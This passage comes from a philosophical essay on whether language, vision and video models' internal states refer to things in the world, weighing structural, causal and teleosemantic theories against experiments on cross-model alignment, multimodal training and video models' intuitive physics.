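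Even a perfect match between a text model and a vision model would only connect one set of internal states to another. Suppose that on a distant planet, animals called zogs look nothing like dogs but appear with ropes, rafts and weights exactly as often as dogs appear with leashes, boats and anchors, and that everything else on the two planets corresponds in the same way. A vision model trained on pictures from that planet would have the same distances between its states as one trained on ours. Blind matching would pair our text model's state for "dog" with the vision model's state for zogs, and the fit would be perfect. But our text model isn't about zogs, because nobody who wrote its training text ever encountered one.

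The obvious difference between dogs and zogs is that dogs caused people to write the text. Putnam considered this sort of reply and objected that "cause" is just another word, which we could reinterpret like the rest. His critics answered that causation itself connects a word to a thing, whatever we mean by "causation". If they are right, Putnam's argument doesn't threaten reference in general. But their answer is incompatible with pure structuralism, because whether dogs or zogs caused the text makes no difference to the distances between a model's states.

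A more modest view is that causal contact fixes what a few states are about and structure fixes the rest. In the symmetrical four-event world, settling that state 1 is about dogs reduces the eight possible assignments to two, and also settling that state 3 is about boats leaves only one. Ramidi and Scharp describe a simulation of early word learning, by Aho and colleagues, that illustrates the idea. A learner received two new words and two new images and paired them in the way that best fitted the concepts it already had. Guessing would be right half the time, but the learner was right about 80% of the time when it knew about 21 concepts and about 90% when it knew 83.

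This view of how structure could contribute to content seems promising. But on this view each model needs its own causal contact, and agreement with another model can't replace it. A vision model plausibly has some contact with dogs through photographs. A text model's contact is through people who write about dogs, so whether it counts depends on how one answers the objections to premise 4.

### Whether a model uses the structure

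Most structuralists accept that correspondences are too easy to find for correspondence alone to fix content. Williams adapts two further conditions from Nicholas Shea's work. The system's processing must be sensitive to the relations among its states, and the system's success must depend on how closely those relations match the thing represented.

Shea gives an example that fails the first condition. The neurons in a brain may differ slightly in colour, and with enough ingenuity one could map their shades onto something in the person's surroundings. But no process in the brain depends on these differences, so the shades represent nothing. Distances in an embedding space could likewise play no part in a network's processing, since researchers can calculate them whether or not the network uses them.

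Williams finds some evidence that language models use certain relations. Merullo and colleagues found that when a language model answers a question about the capital of Poland, some of its layers add a vector that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw". When they added the same vector while the model was processing "China", it tended to produce "Beijing". However, the intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, and it concerned one specific relation. It doesn't show that models generally use the distance between embeddings, which most comparisons between models measure.

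Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested whether the structure that models share affects what they do. For each word, they calculated which direction of push to a model's internal state would most increase its tendency to produce that word. In language models, a push towards "dog" should also raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". The angles between directions predict these side effects, so the structure of the directions bears on the model's behaviour.

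They then used 1,446 words, excluding "dog" and "elephant", to fit a rotation from the directions of a language model, such as the text-only Llama-3.1-8B, to those of Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. Next, they subtracted Llama's direction for "dog" from its direction for "elephant", rotated the difference and added it to Qwen3-VL's encoding of a photograph of a dog. After this change, Qwen3-VL's output identified the animal as an elephant.

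In a more careful test, they put two photographs of dogs side by side and changed the encoding of only one half. They repeated this with other pairs of objects and with four language models:

| What they did to one half of the picture | How often Qwen3-VL reported the new object there |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05% |
| Added a direction using a rotation fitted on mismatched words | 0% |
| Added a direction rotated from a language model | 92% |
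| Added Qwen3-VL's own direction | 100% |
| Replaced that half with a real photograph of the object | 90% |

When the questions were about an object's features and did not name the object, 74% of Qwen3-VL's answers changed to fit the new one. The rotated direction therefore did more than make the model output the word "elephant". This is good evidence for sensitivity, and a neighbour score could not provide it, because here a direction derived from text changed how another model handled a picture.

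But it is weaker evidence that text and vision independently lead to the same structure. Qwen3-VL learned from pictures paired with text, so it could have learned to arrange visual input the way language does. The same is true of SDXL, an image generator. Murphy and Brostow made SDXL draw a different object from the one in its prompt in 55% of cases, but they did so by changing its encoding of the prompt, which comes from text encoders trained on captioned pictures.

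To avoid this problem, they also tested 19 image classifiers that had never received text and had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 numbered classes. A language model's direction for a class name, once rotated, multiplied the odds of the right class by about 20. On a logarithmic scale, this was only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own direction. Closely related classes also rose about two thirds as much. Transfer from the classifiers to the language models was about as weak, at 20%.

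The classifiers didn't receive the names of the classes, but people had sorted the training photographs by those names. If people put huskies in one class and wolves in another, a classifier learns to separate them, just as a language model learns to separate the words. Murphy and Brostow found no such agreement for DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learned from unlabelled pictures. Even with a simple classifier added on top, their directions matched the language models' directions less well than those of networks with random layers did. This may be partly because these models never learned to output a category, so they may have no natural direction towards "dog". Still, shared structure that demonstrably affects behaviour has so far turned up only in models that learned from human words or categories.

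### Success at what?

Williams's other condition is harder to test because it depends on what counts as success. He gives the example of a frog whose brain states happen to mirror the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain uses those states, the match with the asteroids doesn't help explain how the frog catches flies, so the states don't represent asteroids.

For a language model, the serious alternative is that its states refer to the statistics of words. Its arrangement of colour words may match how similar the colours are, but it may also match how people use the words. If the model succeeds because of the second match, the first is a side effect. When Murphy and Brostow repeated the Qwen3-VL test with GloVe vectors, which summarize how often words occur near one another, they could still change the reported object 51% of the time, compared with 87% for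 the directions from language models. The language models do better, but their advantage could come from subtler facts about word use.

To work out what counts as success for a language model, Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków. For a while hardly anyone hears of it, and people go on writing that the capital is Warsaw. A language model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people will write.

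Williams decides between these descriptions by looking at how training shaped the model. Next-token prediction rewards the likely continuation of a sentence even when it is false. Many models then go through further training that favours the kinds of answer people rate highly. Williams argues that when raters prefer accurate answers, the model can acquire the task of getting things right.

One could object that raters reward whatever they believe. In the Kraków example, raters who hadn't heard the news would also prefer "Warsaw", so this training rewards agreement with people's beliefs, which are usually but not always true. A defender could reply that a frog that snaps at a pellet has failed, even though flies and pellets look alike to it, because the habit persisted by catching flies. Likewise, raters' beliefs may be useful in training mainly because they are mostly true. The comparison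 is imperfect, since a frog that eats only pellets will starve, while a model that repeats its raters' mistakes may still get high ratings.

Even a model that has only ever predicted tokens might represent the world in order to predict them. Williams's example is text in the style of someone who is bad at geography. A model could predict this text by starting from the real capitals and then adding plausible mistakes. If so, the accuracy of its predictions would depend on how well some of its states match real geography.

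He proposes an experiment to find out. People often mention Australia with Sydney and Nigeria with Lagos, though neither city is the capital. So a researcher could adjust a model's states to match the real capitals more closely, or to match which names occur together, and see which change helps the model more. For a model that only predicts text, "helps" has to mean that it predicts better, not that its answers are truer.

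An experiment by Chen and colleagues comes close. They pushed a model's states away from the coordinates of the cities in its input, and the model then identified the cities' countries less accurately. But they judged the answers by geography rather than by how probable they were as text, and they didn't test a rival match between the states and word statistics. Williams therefore regards it as an open question whether text-only models represent the world.

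A comparison of kernels can't settle whether matching structure fixes what states refer to, because it measures only how similar two structures are. If a text model and a vision model both match the world's structure closely but only the vision model relies on that match to succeed, their similarity score will be just as high as if both relied on it.

### No standard of error

When Qwen3-VL reports an elephant in a photograph of a dog, we call the answer wrong because we know what the photograph shows. Landau and Keren argue that alignment between models doesn't provide a standard for judging correctness. It can show that two systems arrange their inputs similarly, but not which of those inputs a state represents correctly and which it misrepresents.

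Suppose a vision model places a photograph of a fox at dusk among its photographs of dogs, and a text model places the caption, "a reddish animal crossing the road at night", among its descriptions of dogs. The neighbour score counts this as agreement, whether both models have mistaken a fox for a dog or their states represent something broader, such as *dog or dog-like animal in bad light*, in which case neither has made a mistake. If the vision model had placed the photograph among foxes, the score would be lower, but we couldn't tell from it which model was wrong. This is the disjunction problem again. Comparing two systems doesn't solve it, because they can share a disjunctive content as easily as a simple one.

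A structuralist can reply that a map may put one town on the wrong side of a river and still be a map of that town, because the rest of the map is accurate enough to settle which town it is. Similarly, a model's state might be about whales because of its overall place in the structure, but misrepresent them by being too close to the states for fish. This reply requires choosing the assignment that fits best overall while allowing some mismatch, and the results for scans and molecules show that the best overall fit can be the wrong one. It also covers only mistakes about how kinds of thing are related. Explaining why applying the state to a particular fox is an error requires saying what the state was applied to, and that again depends on what caused it.

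Landau and Keren suggest that a stronger version of the platonic representation hypothesis might have to compare the roles states play in particular tasks. Tasks would provide a standard of success and failure, so this version could at least distinguish error from accuracy.

### A network assembled by chance

Suppose a random number generator fills a file with numbers that happen to be exactly the weights of a trained vision model. Nobody trained this network, and no photograph was used to produce it. But given the same pictures, it will produce the same embeddings as the trained model. It will also have the same neighbour scores with every language model, match their words equally well without paired examples, and respond the same way to every push.

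Landau and Keren discuss the best-known case of this kind, Donald Davidson's Swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical copy of a man. The copy walks and talks as he does, but it has never met anyone or learned anything. On a traditional teleosemantic theory, its thoughts aren't about anything, because it has no history that could give its states functions. On such a theory, the accidental network's states wouldn't be about anything either, for the same reason.

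If content depends on history, premise 5 is false as it stands, since two networks can have exactly the same alignment when only one has content. Alignment can still be evidence, because a network with a billion weights has so many possible settings that we can ignore the chance of hitting on a trained one by accident. If a network aligns with others on dogs and leashes, we can therefore be practically certain that it was trained. We would have to study the training to learn whether it gave the network states about dogs or only about pixels that accompany dogs.

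Shea's theory is less strict about the past. As Landau and Keren explain, he accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but holds that they can acquire it as he interacts with his surroundings and learns from success and failure. An accidental network could do the same if it went on training. It might not even need more training, because on Shea's theory a system's contribution to its own persistence can also create functions. If people kept the network running because it was good at recognizing dogs, its success would help explain why it was still there.

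A structuralist would answer that the accidental network represents dogs from the start. If spilled ink dried by chance into an accurate map of Corsica, a hiker could find her way with it as well as with a printed map, because the lines of both match the coast and the roads. On this view, a structure works now because it matches the world, and its history explains how it came to match. It would be odd if only one of two networks represented anything when both gave the same correct answers for the same mechanical reasons.

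This answer has some force, particularly against theories on which Swampman can't think about the glass of water he is reaching for. But the ink also matches any coastline of the same shape, including one on another planet. It is a map of Corsica in the hiker's hands because she uses it in Corsica. Similarly, if someone took a copy of the accidental network to the planet of the zogs, relabelled its outputs and used it to find zogs, its weights and the distances between its states would stay the same. But a structuralist who cares about use would have to say that the copy's states were now about zogs. So the structuralist can do without a network's past only by relying on its present surroundings and uses, which a comparison between two models doesn't measure either.

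## What training on paired images and text changes

Many current models learn from pictures as well as text. If a text-only model's states are only about words, training on captioned photographs of dogs might make some of them about dogs, but it could improve the model in several ways without changing what any of its states are about.

### Four kinds of change

Photographs could make a language model's state for Dalmatians more accurate. If the model describes newborn Dalmatians as spotted, pictures of white puppies could correct it. Photographs could also help the model make finer distinctions, such as between Norwich terriers, whose ears stand up, and Norfolk terriers, whose ears fold over. If nothing had yet settled whether a state was about dogs or about whatever people call dogs, photographs could make its content more determinate. Or they could change what a state is about, from the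 word "dog" to the animal.

Gains in accuracy and discrimination are the easiest effects of paired training to measure, but they don't show what a model's internal state is about. Learning from photographs that Dalmatians are born white corrects a state only if that state was already about Dalmatians. If it was about how people use the word "Dalmatian", it may have been accurate before, and the photographs changed what it was about instead of correcting it. The model's test scores would go up in both cases.

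Theories of content differ on what it takes for a state to become about something new. On a causal theory, photographs matter because they let dogs affect the state without anyone describing them. A causal theorist who thought the state was about the word "dog" can now say it is about dogs, since they are a common cause of the word and the pictures. One who already thought it was about dogs will say only that dogs have gained another way to cause it. Either way, one can still give the disjunction reply that the state might be about "this word or those pixels".

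On a teleosemantic theory, a new route changes a state's content only if training also gives the state a new function, and that depends on which mistakes the training corrected. On a structural theory, content changes if the relations among states change, or if the model starts to succeed by relying on a different correspondence. An interpretive theorist asks whether treating the model as having beliefs about dogs now explains its behaviour better. If the model can identify whether the dog in a new photograph is asleep, we have a reason to credit it with a belief about that dog. But someone who already credited it with beliefs about dogs because of its conversation might say that it only has more of them now.

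### Two ways to add pictures

Adding pictures takes less compute when researchers attach a vision model to a finished language model. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in two stages in *Learning to See Before Seeing*. A vision encoder turned each picture into 576 lists of numbers, and a small adapter, called a projector, converted these into a form the language model could process like tokens. The researchers first trained only the projector, on a million captioned pictures. They then fine-tuned the system on 3.5 million instructions with answers, about 2 million of which came with pictures.

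The first stage is a useful test case for the theories because it doesn't change the language model's weights. Pictures can cause only states that the language model could already form. The relations among its states for "dog", "wolf" and "leash" stay the same, so a structuralist has little reason to think their content changes. A causal theorist may think their content does change, because a dog in front of a camera can now cause the state for "dog". On a teleosemantic theory, this training gives functions first to the projector, the only part it shaped. The language model's states could acquire new functions during fine-tuning.

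In systems of this kind, the training error usually measures how badly the model predicts the caption. If a photograph shows a dog on a leash and the caption mentions only the dog, training doesn't reward the projector for passing on information about the leash. If the caption wrongly calls a husky a wolf, training rewards "wolf". Over a million pictures, though, the best way to predict captions is usually to get the animal right, because most captions are true. Training therefore rewards agreement with the picture indirectly, to the extent that the captions describe it correctly.

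The alternative is to train on pictures and text together from the start. CLIP, for example, learns to match pictures to captions, and BLIP learns to write captions as well as match them. BLIP also writes new captions for badly captioned pictures and then trains on the result (Milano and Nolfi, 2026, *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*). This can remove noise, but if BLIP repeatedly makes the same mistake in its captions, it may then learn that mistake. Other systems convert pictures into tokens and learn to predict those tokens along with words.

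| Method | Which states pictures can newly cause | What training compares |
|---|---|---|
| Projector added to an unchanged language model | States formed from text | Predicted words with the caption |
| Fine-tuning on questions about pictures | States formed from text, then revised | Predicted words with a written answer |
| Matching, as in CLIP | States formed from both, in a shared space | Pictures with captions |
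| Predicting words and picture tokens together | States formed from both | Predicted words with the text, and predicted picture tokens with the picture |

Only the last method directly penalizes the model for getting a picture wrong, so the model could no longer ignore the leash just because nobody mentioned it. This seems like progress, but the distality problem arises for pixels as well as words.

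Any of these methods can also give one system two routes to dogs, as the constitutive reading of the test requires. The routes aren't fully independent if the vision encoder learned from captions, as Han and colleagues' usual encoder did. They also tried DINOv2 and MAE, which learn from pictures alone and so provide a more independent second route.

### Answering without the picture

A model trained on pictures and text doesn't necessarily use the pictures. Han and colleagues showed this by adding a step they call blind visual instruction tuning. Before the usual fine-tuning, they trained the model on the same kind of questions and answers about pictures but withheld the pictures. One of their larger models then scored 39.6% overall on tests with pictures, compared with 38.6% without the extra step. Its score on questions that required knowledge rose from 29.0% to 31.3%, while its score on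 reading text and charts fell from 23.6% to 22.6%.

Part of the gain probably came from learning the format of the questions. But some answers can be guessed from the wording of the question, and the training rewards a good guess as much as an answer based on the picture. Han and colleagues asked several models from 2025 which of four things was visible in a picture, without supplying one. Some models replied that there was no picture. Others, including GPT-5, chose "a person's arm", although no arm had caused that answer.

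In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, six vision-language models received pictures and text that disagreed. The models gave less weight to whichever was less reliable, but they adjusted only 11% to 82% as much as an ideal observer would, and many of their answers copied the text. In a related test, a robot controller was trained on scenes in which a visual tag always identified the task. It never learned to use the tag, because the written instructions were enough to fit the training data.

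Showing a model a picture of a dog next to the word "dog" may not create a useful route from dogs to the model's state. Training creates one only if the picture helps with something the text leaves open. A researcher could test whether a particular model has such a route by changing the animal in the photograph while keeping the question the same.

### What text provides without pictures

Text-only models already have a good deal of visual knowledge. Han and colleagues cite work by Sharma and colleagues in which language models wrote code that drew scenes. The drawings were good enough to train a vision model that worked on real photographs.

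Han and colleagues trained more than 100 language models on different mixtures of text to find out which text this knowledge comes from, and attached the same vision encoder to most of them. Descriptions of how things look helped, but the benefit levelled off quickly. Code, mathematics and science helped more, and kept helping until they made up about 75% of the text. The best mixture for answering questions about pictures was about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description.

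Some visual abilities depended much more on the pictures. When the researchers removed examples about perception from the fine-tuning data, scores dropped most on reading text in pictures and on general questions about what the pictures showed. Removing examples about reasoning had less effect. This suggests that text provides much of what a model needs to draw conclusions from a scene, while visual training helps it identify what is in the scene. Text's contribution has limits, though. A language model trained only on reasoning about code gave longer explanations of its answers to visual questions than one trained without it, but an automated judge rated fewer than 10% of those explanations logically sound.

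Raising the share of reasoning text in a language model's training data also tended to raise its neighbour scores with vision models, up to a share of 75%, but at 100% the scores fell. Han and colleagues suggest this is because code and pictures are both highly structured, for instance in having wholes that contain parts. If that's right, it complicates premise 4 of the argument from convergence, because some of the agreement would come from abstract patterns and not from dogs and leashes in particular. The evidence for this explanation is fairly weak, since better language models might match vision models more closely for other reasons.

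A language model's agreement with a vision model can also increase without further training. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, gave captions to text-only Qwen3 models and asked them to imagine seeing or hearing what each caption described. Each model wrote a 128-token continuation, and the researchers averaged its internal states over those tokens. The instruction to see raised the neighbour score with DINOv2 and lowered it with a model trained on sounds. The instruction to hear did the opposite.

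For example, one caption named a dish, "Nasi goreng Pattaya". Without an instruction to see, the largest model wrote about where the dish is popular, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a Sri Lankan lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the instruction, the model wrote about fried rice, omelette and toppings, and the caption's nearest neighbours were other foods. Adding random visual words to the captions lowered the score, so the descriptions had to suit the scene.

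Wang and colleagues also tested whether the instruction improved answers. A vision-language model described pictures, and a text-only model answered yes-or-no questions from the descriptions. Asking the text-only model to imagine the scene raised its accuracy from 64.8% to 67.1%, or about 55 more correct answers out of 2,334.

A few words of instruction in a prompt can increase a language model's agreement with a vision model. This effect has been described as making the language model's representations perceptually grounded. That may be a fair description of how the representations are arranged, but the instruction gives the model no new contact with the things the text describes, such as rice or omelettes. So an increase in agreement after training on pictures isn't good evidence that the model's states have become about something new.

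### What visual training adds

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's ratings to test which parts of human concepts a model can learn from text. The ratings covered 18 features. Seven were not directly sensory, such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to imagine what it stands for. Six concerned the senses, such as how much people experience flowers by smelling, and five concerned actions with parts of the body.

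People differ in their ratings, so Xu and colleagues used agreement between pairs of people as a benchmark. They counted a model as matching people on a feature if they found no good evidence that it agreed with a person less than people agreed with each other.

| Model | Training data | Non-sensory features matched | Sensory features matched | Motor features matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
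| GPT-4 | Text and pictures | 7 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini | Text and pictures | 3 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |

All four models did best on the non-sensory features, and GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 on the others. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reported that the correlation with human ratings of how strongly people experience things by sight rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4.

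GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides being trained on images, so Xu and colleagues checked whether its gains were concentrated where images should help. They measured how strongly each feature correlated with the visual feature in the human ratings. The strength of this correlation explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, but only 26% in Gemini's gains over PaLM. Touch was among the features that correlated with vision, which makes sense because a picture of a cactus is a good clue to how it feels.

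This is reasonable evidence that pictures help, but other explanations remain. Xu and colleagues mention that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4, so pictures can't be the only way to reach that level. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study by Wu and colleagues in which training on some of the human ratings considerably improved models' sensory ratings, again without pictures. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, ask how much sensory experience language already contains, and these results suggest it contains quite a lot.

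The rating task may also make the models seem more like people than they are. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports a large, consistent difference between people and 21 language models when both listed properties of abstract concepts instead of rating them. So models may match people's ratings of a word without associating the word with the same things.

The ratings are also hard to use as evidence about content. The models at first replied that they had no body, so Xu and colleagues reworded the questions to ask how much *human beings* experience each thing, which made the right answers facts about people. A model that improves on this test has become more accurate about human experience or better at distinguishing experiences, but this doesn't show that its state for "flower" has changed from being about a word to being about flowers.

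A cleaner experiment would continue training three copies of one language model: one on captions alone, one on captions with their pictures, and one on captions with the wrong pictures. Comparing them would separate the effect of matching pictures from the effects of extra text and of processing any pictures at all. It could show how visual training affects accuracy and discrimination, but not whether the models' states had come to be about something new.

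*Symbols and grounding in large language models* suggests that if the representations of a text-only model and a grounded one don't measurably differ, there is little basis for claiming that grounding matters. This is sensible if the aim is to model human behaviour, as it is in that paper. But if content depends on history, the argument doesn't apply to what states are about, as the example of the network assembled by chance showed.

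### Whether reference requires perception

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that training on pictures is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's states to refer to things in the world. They distinguish referential grounding, which connects a state to a thing in the world, from four other kinds of grounding. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, summarizes the others as connections to sensory or motor representations, to other words, to the shared understanding of speakers, and to a body of knowledge. He thinks Coelho Mollo and Millière haven't solved the grounding problem but agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters.

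Training on pictures as well as text might not be enough to make a model's words refer to things in the world. When a model links the word "dog" to a picture of a dog, it links one representation to another. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that models such as CLIP learn which pictures and words tend to occur together, much as a language model learns which words tend to occur together. If statistics about words don't make a language model's words refer, it's not obvious why statistics about words and pixels would.

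"The Vector Grounding Problem" combines a causal condition on representation with a teleosemantic one: a state must carry information about something in the world, and it must have been selected for carrying that information. The paper argues that a text-only model can meet both conditions without pictures, because text carries information about the world and further training on human feedback can select for states that help the model get facts right. It also argues that adding pictures isn't enough, because a model trained only to match them with captions might never have been selected for carrying information about, say, dogs.

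I find the case against sufficiency stronger than the case against necessity. The case against sufficiency shows that adding a camera doesn't automatically satisfy a teleosemantic theory, although a causal theorist who thinks the right kind of route is enough could still disagree. The case against necessity depends on human feedback selecting for truth and not just for what people believe. The example of Poland's capital raised the same difficulty for Williams.

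Stevan Harnad made the best-known argument on the other side. He imagined someone who knows no language trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each unfamiliar symbol leads only to more unfamiliar symbols. Harnad concluded that some symbols must be connected to the world in another way, and proposed that the senses connect them. *Language writ large* applies this argument to current language models, which it describes as completely lacking the sensorimotor grounding that connects people's words to their referents.

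The dictionary argument supports the claim that a system needs some connection to the world besides definitions, but it doesn't show that the connection has to run through the system's own senses. Hilary Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he could still use "elm" to refer to elms because other people could tell them apart. Senses wouldn't be enough on their own either, because they don't remove the distality problem.

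*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what reference achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière deliberately leave understanding aside, and their narrower question is worth asking because someone can refer to quarks while understanding very little about them. But an opponent could accept their conclusion and still think that a text-only model lacks something important, such as knowing what a dog looks like.

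### What people born blind know

People who have never seen are the closest human comparison. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports that people born blind agree with sighted people about most aspects of how animals look, and that the two groups differ most about colour. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born with little or no sight had concepts of colour similar to those of sighted people.

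These findings fit the distinction between kinds of change. If a blind woman believes that polar bears are brown, we say she is wrong about the colour of polar bears, not that her belief is only about the word "brown". She may also be less able than a sighted person to say which of two shades is closer to a third. If she gained her sight, she could become more accurate and discriminate more finely, but few people would say she had only then begun to think about colours. So perceiving a property doesn't seem to be necessary for thinking about it.

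The comparison with blind people is also less favourable to text-only models because a blind person can stroke a dog, hear it bark and feel it pull on a leash, so her knowledge of its shape needn't come from language. Colour is a better test, because she can't touch or hear it. The stars are another example. For most of history people could detect them only by sight, but a person born blind can still wonder how far away they are.

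But even then she has other senses, and she learned the word "star" from people she could hear and touch. An opponent of Coelho Mollo and Millière can say that she borrows the reference of "star" from those people, and that only someone who already refers to some things directly can borrow in this way. On this view, a text-only model could not borrow reference, because it would not refer to anything directly. Photographs would give the model its first direct contact with anything, and that might allow even its states for magnetism and the number seven, which no photograph shows, to be about those things.

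## What training on video prediction changes

A photograph shows a dog at one instant, while a video can show the same dog from several sides, in changing light, and before and after it walks behind a sofa. A model that learns to predict video might therefore do best by keeping track of the dog.

Occlusion makes this especially plausible. While the dog is behind the sofa, none of the pixels in the current frame come from it. If a model has a state that lasts through the gap and helps it predict where the dog will come out, that state doesn't depend on the current frame alone. Training needs no labels or descriptions because it compares the model's prediction with the rest of the video, though people still choose what to film.

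*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over what a model learns from predicting video. Supporters of video prediction argue that a model can't predict the next frame without knowing how objects move and that things fall. Sceptics reply that it only has to reproduce common patterns from a very large training set.

The distality problem also arises for video models, because they might learn only rules about sequences of pixels. One such rule is that when a brown patch disappears at the left edge of a grey region, a brown patch usually appears at the right edge soon afterwards. In simple videos, this rule predicts as well as a model of a dog passing behind a sofa. But if the dog turns round behind the sofa or leaves in someone's arms, the pixel rule needs a new clause for each case, while a model of the dog and the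 sofa stays fairly simple. So it matters whether video models succeed where simple pixel rules fail.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a related criterion. A network contains a world model if a simple function can compute facts about the world from the network's internal states. It has *learned* that model only if no equally simple function can compute the same facts from its input. In a video of a white ball on a black background, the average position of the bright pixels gives the ball's position, so finding that position inside a network shows little about what the network has learned. When the ball is behind a screen, the current frame no longer gives its position in this way, though earlier frames still provide clues.

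### Predicting pixels and predicting embeddings

Video models differ in what they predict. A pixel predictor such as VideoMAEv2 learns in three steps:

1. The training procedure hides patches of a video.
2. The network encodes the visible patches and estimates the pixel values of the hidden ones.
3. The procedure compares these estimates with the actual pixels and adjusts the network to reduce the error.

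Meta's V-JEPA is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, which predicts in a *latent space*, a space of learned embeddings:

1. The training procedure hides part of a video.
2. An encoder converts the visible part into embeddings, and a predictor estimates the embeddings of the hidden part.
3. A slowly updated copy of the encoder processes the full video, and the procedure reduces the difference between its embeddings and the predicted ones.

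A made-up example shows why this might favour objects. Suppose a hidden region has 900 pixels of grass, which flickers unpredictably, and 100 pixels of dog. Each grass pixel contributes a squared error of 1 whatever the model does. Each dog pixel contributes 4 if the model ignores the dog and 0 if it tracks the dog perfectly. Tracking the dog reduces the total error by 31%, from 1,300 to 900. If an encoder learns to leave out the flicker, tracking the dog reduces the error from 400 to 0.

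Latent prediction makes the distality problem worse in one respect. A pixel predictor's training error is measured against the input, but V-JEPA's is measured against embeddings from its own encoder, which are one step further from the dog. A teleosemantic theorist who infers a state's function directly from the training error might conclude that the predictor's states are about the encoder's states.

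### Impossible events

Developmental psychologists show infants possible and impossible events and measure responses such as how long they look at each. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to video models, using prediction error in place of looking time. Each possible video is paired with a matched impossible one, in which a ball might roll behind a screen and never come out. A model gets a pair right if its error is higher for the impossible video, so guessing scores 50%.

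V-JEPA scored 98% on a test set called IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. VideoMAEv2 did only slightly better than untrained networks. Two multimodal language models, asked to say which video was impossible, also did only slightly better. In a separate comparison on IntPhys, smaller V-JEPA models scored 85.7% on object permanence, compared with 51.4% for untrained networks. The smaller models showed no clear gain on colour changes, solidity or collisions in the test sets that covered them. A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of unique video scored above 70% on every property tested.

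These results favour latent prediction, but V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 also learned from different data, which may explain part of the difference. Garrido and colleagues chose, for each model and property, the context length that gave the highest score. A high score also doesn't show why the impossible video raised the error. When a ball vanishes for no reason, the video breaks a pattern in the pixels as well as a regularity in how balls behave, and either could raise the error.

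Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, separated physics from motion by simulating a ball that falls towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each setting, the ball either stops at the height of the platform or keeps falling:

| | Solid platform | Opening |
|---|---|---|
| Ball stops | Possible | Impossible |
| Ball keeps falling | Impossible | Possible |

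V-JEPA 2, a later version of the model, had a higher average error when the ball stopped, both over the opening and on the solid platform, where stopping was the possible event. With a threshold fitted on separate videos, the error distinguished possible from impossible events 80.7% of the time over the opening but only 27.1% of the time on the platform, so a test that used only the opening would have made the model look good at physics.

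The result comes from one kind of simulated scene. It doesn't show that motion explains the scores on IntPhys or that V-JEPA 2 lacks information about physics. On another set of videos, a simple classifier could tell possible from impossible events 58% of the time using V-JEPA 2's embeddings, compared with 49% using VideoMAE2's. But prediction error is evidently a poor guide to that information. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) similarly notes that prediction error totalled over the whole scene can't distinguish a response to the violation from a response to something else.

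### What happens to a hidden ball

A more direct test is to hide a ball and look at what the model predicts for the hidden region. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, did this with V-JEPA 2. They made pairs of videos that differed only inside the hidden region, where the ball either kept moving or vanished, and checked which video the prediction was closer to.

In the version examined most closely, the prediction was closer to the video with the ball than to the one without it in 92% of scenes when the ball was first hidden. About a quarter of a second later, this had fallen to 0%. The model did better with a stationary ball, keeping it in 41% of scenes on average, but copying the last visible view would have kept it in 97%. The same model scored 84.2% on IntPhys, so a model can do well on a standard test of object permanence even if its predictions quickly lose a hidden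 ball.

The ball did affect the prediction, but too weakly to change the result of the comparison. The encoder also retained much more information about the ball than the predictor used. After a box closed over the ball, a simple classifier could still identify what was inside from the encoder's states for the 3.5 seconds tested. But after half a second, the classifier found the ball in the predictor's output for that region in only 2% of scenes. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) also found that the middle layers of V-JEPA 2's encoder worked better than the final layers for a test of impossible events. The paper suggests that the final layers help predict embeddings and don't need to preserve information about objects.

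Xie and Alanwar's explanation is that the predictor fills gaps from nearby visible patches. During training, V-JEPA 2 predicts blocks that stay hidden for the whole clip, while their surroundings may be visible throughout. The model can often predict the blocks from these surroundings, so it gains little from remembering what was there before. This weakens the argument that video prediction rewards tracking hidden objects, because whether it does depends on what the training hides.

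After training on natural video with regions that became hidden partway through, the predictor kept predicting the presence of a moving ball for 1.1 seconds once it was out of view. But it mostly predicted that the ball had stopped where it was last visible. After 3,000 training steps on simulated containers, it predicted the ball in all scenes with a closed box, up from 5%. Its IntPhys score also rose, but training without containers raised it too.

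### Video generators

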